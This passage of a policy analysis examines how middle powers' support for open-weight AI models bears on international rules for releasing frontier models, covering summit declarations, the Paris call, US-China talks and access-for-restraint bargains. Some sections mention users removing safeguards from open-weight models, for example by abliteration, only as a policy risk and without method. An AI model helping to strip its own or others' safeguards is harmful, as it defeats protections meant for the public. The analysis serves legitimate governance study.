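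One reason is that the ministries that promote AI usually also oversee the institutes that test it, so the minister who receives a warning is often also responsible for the industry that a restriction would hurt. Japan's testing institute belongs to an agency under the economy and industry ministry, and Canada's is part of the industry department. South Korea's is in a research institute under the science ministry, which also runs the contest to build national models. India's is part of the programme that funds AI development. In France, the prime minister's security secretariat and the economy ministry share direction of the institute. This does not mean that ministers suppress findings, and Japan's institute has published results unfavourable to open models.

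Security ministries do not always oppose open weights, because military and intelligence staff want models that run without an internet connection and that no foreign company can switch off. The UK is building such tools, and in January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced an agreement to use Mistral's models on infrastructure that France controls. A defence ministry may therefore want open models for its own use even if it fears how attackers could use them.

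The objectors have also made few demands that an industry ministry would need to refuse. AISI and its Japanese counterpart want organisations to fix flaws faster, which places no burden on AI developers. No government department backs the researchers who want limits on release. They ask for a sacrifice now to prevent a harm that is uncertain and that foreign models might cause anyway, while an industry ministry can point to a company, its jobs and its investors.

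AISI's move to the prime minister's office may show how much the choice of ministry matters, since AISI will send its warnings to a prime minister who is also responsible for national security.

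## Effects on international rules for releasing frontier models

A country that restricts open releases on its own gains little, because its residents can download similar models from abroad. Governments could avoid this problem by agreeing on joint limits, but they have never done so. Middle powers' support for open models may be one reason. Or that support may make no difference, since nearly all the models such limits would cover come from American and Chinese companies.

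### What governments and companies have signed

Governments and AI companies have signed five main texts on advanced AI since 2023. None is a treaty.

| Text | Signatories | Open models | Duty about release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | No mention | None, but developers of the most powerful systems have a special responsibility to test them |
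| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | No separate treatment | Not to deploy a model if its risks stay above the company's own threshold |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | 58 countries, including China, France and India, but not the United States or the UK | Part of a guiding principle | None |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 88 countries and organisations, later 91, including the United States, China, the UK and France | Open-source applications can help AI spread | None |
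| Paris call, November 2026 | Nine governments and about ten companies, but not the United States or China | Developers acknowledge a risk and want to preserve the benefits | None that is specific to weights |

The strongest promise about release came from companies at the Seoul summit. Each promised to set thresholds for severe risk and, in extreme cases, not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. The promise makes no exception for open weights. Its signatories included Meta, Mistral, Cohere, the Emirati institute that develops Falcon, and the Chinese company Zhipu (now Z.ai). But each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether its own models have crossed them. At the same summit, 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on shared thresholds, which would have been harder for a company to adjust for its own convenience.

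France changed the emphasis when it hosted the next summit in February 2025. Governments had concentrated on safety at Bletchley and Seoul, according to RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*. The statement from the AI Action Summit (2025) instead included open AI models in one of its three guiding principles, subject to each country's own rules, and set no shared thresholds. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) counted 58 countries among the signatories. In an analysis, eTrade for all welcomed the change as a move from speculative long-term risks to immediate ones.

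The United States and the UK, which had both refused to sign in Paris, endorsed the New Delhi Declaration a year later. They gave up little, because the full text, published by NewsX (2026), describes almost every initiative as voluntary. The declaration includes a charter for widening access to AI, and its only reference to open source concerns applications that might help AI reach more sectors, "where appropriate". Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* later put the number of endorsers at 91.

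### The Paris call of November 2026

The Paris call is the only one of these texts to mention the removal of safeguards from open-weight models. President Macron presented it on 9 November after a meeting with political leaders, researchers and company executives. In the full text, on Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers "acknowledge" the risk that users will remove or get round safeguards, including by abliteration, and the importance of addressing it "while preserving the benefits of open-weight development".

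Acknowledging a risk does not commit developers to reducing it. Elsewhere in the same text, developers do commit to disclosing their models' capabilities and known risks, and to building ways of shutting models down. But the shutdown commitment covers only operations "within their control", which excludes every copy that someone else has downloaded.

In another passage, which could matter more for open weights, the signatories commit to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, throughout a model's life. If Canada adopted a standard for publishing weights, Cohere would already have promised to follow it. The strength of this promise therefore depends on national rules, and few middle powers have any that apply to releasing a model.

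The signatories include several countries and companies that favour open models. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments that signed on the first day: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch government's list, published the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK. Neither list includes Germany, India or South Korea. The companies that signed include Mistral, Cohere and Hugging Face, alongside OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

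The most important absentees from the Paris Call are the Chinese developers, which publish the strongest open-weight models. The call is the only text that deals with stripping safeguards from such models. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that Google and Meta did not sign either. The American government also stayed out, although its treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the call is too weak. The call sets no shared limits on risk, so governments still have not produced the thresholds they agreed in Seoul to work on.

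### The United Nations and the network of institutes

At the UN, governments have mostly treated openness as a way to spread the benefits of AI. The General Assembly resolution of August 2025 that created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance put open AI models on the dialogue's agenda, along with open-source software and open data. The resolution proposed no limits on releasing open models.

A Security Council meeting on 23 September 2026 focused much more on danger. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio called for governments to license frontier AI. A licensing system could cover open releases, depending on how governments wrote it. The UK supported global standards, while the United States opposed new international structures, according to *AI Leaders Urge UN For Global Safeguards* (Pandey, 2026). *UN security council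 hears AI warning from tech leaders* (The News International, 2026) reports that China called for shared global governance. Washington disagreed with most of the others about whether to have international rules at all.

The network that links the testing institutes began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and its current name refers to measurement and science. Its ten original members included the UK, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Singapore. Members tested Meta's Llama 3.1 in their first joint exercise, and a Mistral model and Google's Gemma 2 in the next. All three models had open weights, so every institute could run an identical copy. The network can therefore help governments agree on what an open model can do, but it has no authority over whether anyone publishes it.

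### Diluting texts that need consensus

A text that needs everyone's agreement can include only what every signatory accepts. A government that relies on open models could therefore remove a limit on releases just by objecting to it during drafting.

The closest to a documented case is the disappearance of the shared thresholds between the Seoul and Paris summits. France had a motive for weakening them, since they might one day have restricted Mistral, and as host of the Paris summit it had influence over the agenda. But Donald Trump also returned to the White House in those nine months, and ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement* reports that his vice president, JD Vance, warned the Paris summit that too much regulation could hold the industry back. The British government refused to sign the summit's statement because it thought the text lacked practical clarity on global governance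 and did not address national security. With the American government opposed to regulation, binding thresholds would probably have failed whatever France wanted.

No known draft contains a limit on open releases that a middle power later removed. Before the New Delhi summit, officials sent member states' delegations a revised version of its text, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026). A full set of such versions, with a record of who requested each change, would show whether pro-open governments weakened any provisions.

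### Winning exemptions

A government can also accept a rule but ask for open models to be exempted. The best-documented success of this kind is the EU's AI Act, which places lighter duties on open models. It is weak evidence about frontier models, however, because the lighter duties do not apply to models with systemic risk.

No international text exempts open-weight models, partly because most contain no duty that a developer would need to be exempted from. The Seoul commitments do contain such a duty, and they apply to open and closed models alike, even though several open-weight developers helped to negotiate or signed them.

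The Paris call may lead to the first real argument about an exemption. Its signatories plan a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. If the framework requires developers to test models with their safeguards removed, many open-weight models will do badly. Their developers could then ask for easier treatment by citing the phrase about preserving the benefits of open-weight development. They could also accept the test and publish only the models that pass, which would be consistent with the same phrase.

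### Hosting developers and files

A developer that faced limits at home could move to a country without them. No developer is known to have moved in order to publish weights, and few have had any reason to until now. China's draft export controls could give some developers a reason to move.

Moving might not work, however. Manus, an AI agent company with Chinese founders, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, but Beijing still opened a review under its export-control rules when Meta agreed to buy it. A developer that moved would also need computing power, and most of the best chips are American. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent capacity, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Washington could put similar pressure on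 a country that took in developers Washington wanted to stop.

A country can host a model's files much more easily than it can host the model's developer. NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations*, part of a report by the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, points out that a state that bans open weights while others allow them has to block foreign websites. One country that declined to join an agreement could undermine it by leaving a single download site online. That country need not be a middle power or have any policy on open models. The danger therefore comes more from gaps in an agreement's membership than from the views of France or Canada in particular.

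### Presenting limits as a way to keep others behind

Limits on open release are hard to defend if other countries think their real purpose is to protect the leaders' advantage, and there is good evidence that people make this accusation. In June 2026, while the G7 discussed trusted partners' access to American models, China's top diplomat called for a global AI cooperation organisation (Stan, *China pitches free AI for the developing world*, 2026). The French technology site Clubic covered the story under a headline that set the G7's "protectionism" against Chinese open models (*Face au protectionnisme du G7, la Chine déroule sa vision pour l'IA*, 2026).

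Middle powers make a related argument themselves. In a United Nations transcript, a speaker presenting France's "third way" warned that countries that only have access to AI systems could suddenly lose it. Anyone who accepts this warning will be suspicious of a rule that removes open models but leaves closed ones on sale.

Experts at a June 2026 workshop, part of a joint Stanford and Carnegie research project, saw the same reaction to the American order against Anthropic. According to Stanford FSI's summary, foreign governments worried mainly about Washington's power to switch models off, and much less about what the models could do. The summary adds that debates about AI sovereignty rarely deal with catastrophic risks, which many countries consider remote.

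The accusation could therefore make an agreement harder to reach, although nobody has formally proposed one yet. The American order contributed more to the suspicion than pro-open middle powers' declarations about openness did, and China has an obvious interest in encouraging it.

### Decisions in Washington and Beijing

The opposite view is that middle powers' support for open-weight models does very little to weaken international rules. Even if all of them supported strict limits, Moonshot and Z.ai could keep publishing their models until the Chinese government told them to stop. The US government has similar authority over the companies that make the strongest closed models.

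The United States and China have begun to discuss AI risks without other governments. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to start new talks on AI safety (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Their September summit in Washington ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). It did produce a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) confirms from both governments' statements.

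The US-China talks have come close to addressing the release of models but have not done so. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen nine days later, the AI result Bessent announced was that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. He also told CNBC that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead, which is a policy of staying ahead of open-weight models rather than negotiating limits on them.

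Testing before release could still give both governments a common basis for deciding which models to hold back, if they tested in similar ways. Trump makes this less likely in the short term. He said in September that he was reluctant to add safeguards that might make the United States lose its lead. Many American companies also oppose restrictions, although they conceded in a July letter that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", according to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026).

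The American government also objects to new international bodies, whatever their subject. Before a G20 meeting in September, a White House official said that Washington would ask members not to create any institutions to govern AI (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). Canada, which has given open-source AI one of its warmest official endorsements, signalled that it would push for more attention to safety and public trust. It was therefore asking for more international governance than the United States, which has most of the leading closed models. The UK and France also support open models and have both called for joint action on frontier AI, so such support does not make a government hostile to international rules.

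The US government has taken some account of allies' preferences on open models. A 2024 NTIA report named South Korea, Taiwan, the Philippines, France and Poland as economies that actively support open models, and counted better relations with such partners among the benefits of leaving weights available. The report advised against restricting open weights at that time. But it also gave commercial and strategic reasons, such as getting other countries to build on American models, and these would probably have been enough to justify the same advice.

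Middle powers could have more influence after a deal between the United States and China to limit open-weight releases than before one. If American and Chinese companies stopped publishing their strongest models, the best open weights in the world might come from Mistral or from South Korea's frontier project. France and South Korea would then have to choose between joining the limits and keeping the lead that the limits had given them. The United States and China could negotiate the deal without middle powers, but they would need those countries' cooperation within a year or two.

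### Trading access for restraint

A government that wants open models as insurance might give some of them up for a better guarantee of access. The Stanford summary describes a version of this bargain, in which the United States would offer assured access to frontier models in exchange for commitments on safety and security. If the bargain covered open weights, a middle power would agree to limits on the most dangerous releases and keep its access to closed models in return.

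Under such a deal, Washington would promise not to cut the partner off, or to do so only for agreed reasons and with notice. The partner would stop its own developers from publishing models above a threshold, tell domestic hosts not to offer such models, and support the same limits internationally. But the partner's developers rarely make models that would cross the threshold. The United States would be making its promise in return for restraint that requires very little of France or Japan and doesn't affect Chinese releases. Washington has also shown no sign of wanting such a deal, since its own policy is to encourage American open models.

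The bargain makes more sense if China takes part or if middle powers catch up, because their restraint would then have some value. It also works better for some countries than others. The Stanford summary suggests that a state needs something the United States wants, such as India's data or Brazil's energy. It warns that a country may be able to use such leverage only once, because American companies would then look for other suppliers.

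#### Who checks

Anyone can see when a model's weights are published, so Washington would know within hours if a partner's developer had broken the agreement. It is harder to decide before release whether a model is dangerous enough to hold back. Developers testing their own models have an interest in passing them, and American testers would in effect have a veto over American companies' competitors. The network of institutes is the most plausible body to make this decision, since a result that several countries have reproduced is hard to dismiss as self-serving.

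Building such a system has some support. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei told the Security Council that states need evaluation and verification systems to assess frontier models. The Paris call's signatories plan to publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format and share their methods. The Élysée's version, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), also lists verification among the urgent priorities, though the word does not appear in the Canadian version.

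A partner government can check whether its access works now, but it can't test the American guarantee until the US government has a reason to break it.

#### After another cut-off

If the United States broke the agreement, the partner would have lost its closed models after helping to keep the best open ones off the market. How reliable the promise has to be depends on how much this would hurt. Let *G* be the yearly value of guaranteed access, *S* the yearly safety benefit of the limits, *L* the extra loss from not having the withheld open models in a year when access fails, and *q* the chance that access holds in any one year. The bargain is worth accepting if

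*q × G + S > (1 − q) × L*

If *G* is €40 million, *S* is €10 million and *L* is €150 million, the partner should accept only if *q* is above 74%, which means expecting a failure in fewer than about one year in four. These figures are invented, but the June 2026 order has made many governments doubt that *q* is high. The Stanford summary lists distrust of American assurances as a main obstacle.

The partner may find it easier to reduce *L* than to make Washington more reliable. Limits on public release could still allow a developer to give its weights to its own government. If Mistral installed a withheld dangerous model on the French state's servers, France would lose much less in a cut-off than a country without a developer. Governments could also deposit withheld models with a trusted institution, which would release them to members if access failed. If this cut *L* to €30 million, the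 bargain would be worth accepting at any *q* above 29%. Each extra copy would make theft or leaks more likely, so the number of holders would have to stay small.

The United States could also offer its partners model weights instead of promises of access. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that Washington should make safer open-weight models a national priority, or it will leave open-weight development to China. A partner that had downloaded a good American model would keep it whatever the next administration did. This would guarantee access better than any treaty clause, but the model would need safeguards that still work after release.

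An agreement could also free the partner from its commitments as soon as access stopped. That would deter a cut-off a little, but the partner would still need usable models on the day it happened, which the deposit of weights would help provide.

However well the rules are drafted, a government that does not believe in the danger will see limits on releases only as a concession, and will concede as little as possible. According to the Stanford summary, this will probably change if powerful models spread and cause serious harm across borders, for example by disabling critical infrastructure. The UK takes the danger seriously and wants access to the best models, so it would be a more natural first partner than most.

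### What would show a real effect

Middle powers are not known to have blocked a written proposal to limit the release of certain models when the United States and China were both willing to accept it. Such a case would be the clearest evidence of harm, but drafts, votes or negotiators' accounts would have to show who objected and whether open models were the reason. The failure of a proposal that the United States also opposed would be very weak evidence.

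Weaker effects might show up sooner in the common framework that the Paris call promises. Removing a requirement to test open-weight models with their safeguards stripped out, or applying it only to closed models, would count against the pro-open governments. Keeping the requirement would count in their favour if a developer such as Mistral delayed a release because of it. Accepting a limit that disadvantages a national champion is much better evidence of a government's priorities than signing a declaration.

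The next opportunity may be the G20 in 2027, where the UK hopes for an agreement. The G20 cannot bind its members, but governments often cite its language when they make rules at home. If the UK proposed licensing along the lines Bengio suggested, Canada, France, Japan and South Korea would have to say in public whether publishing the weights of a frontier model should require a licence.
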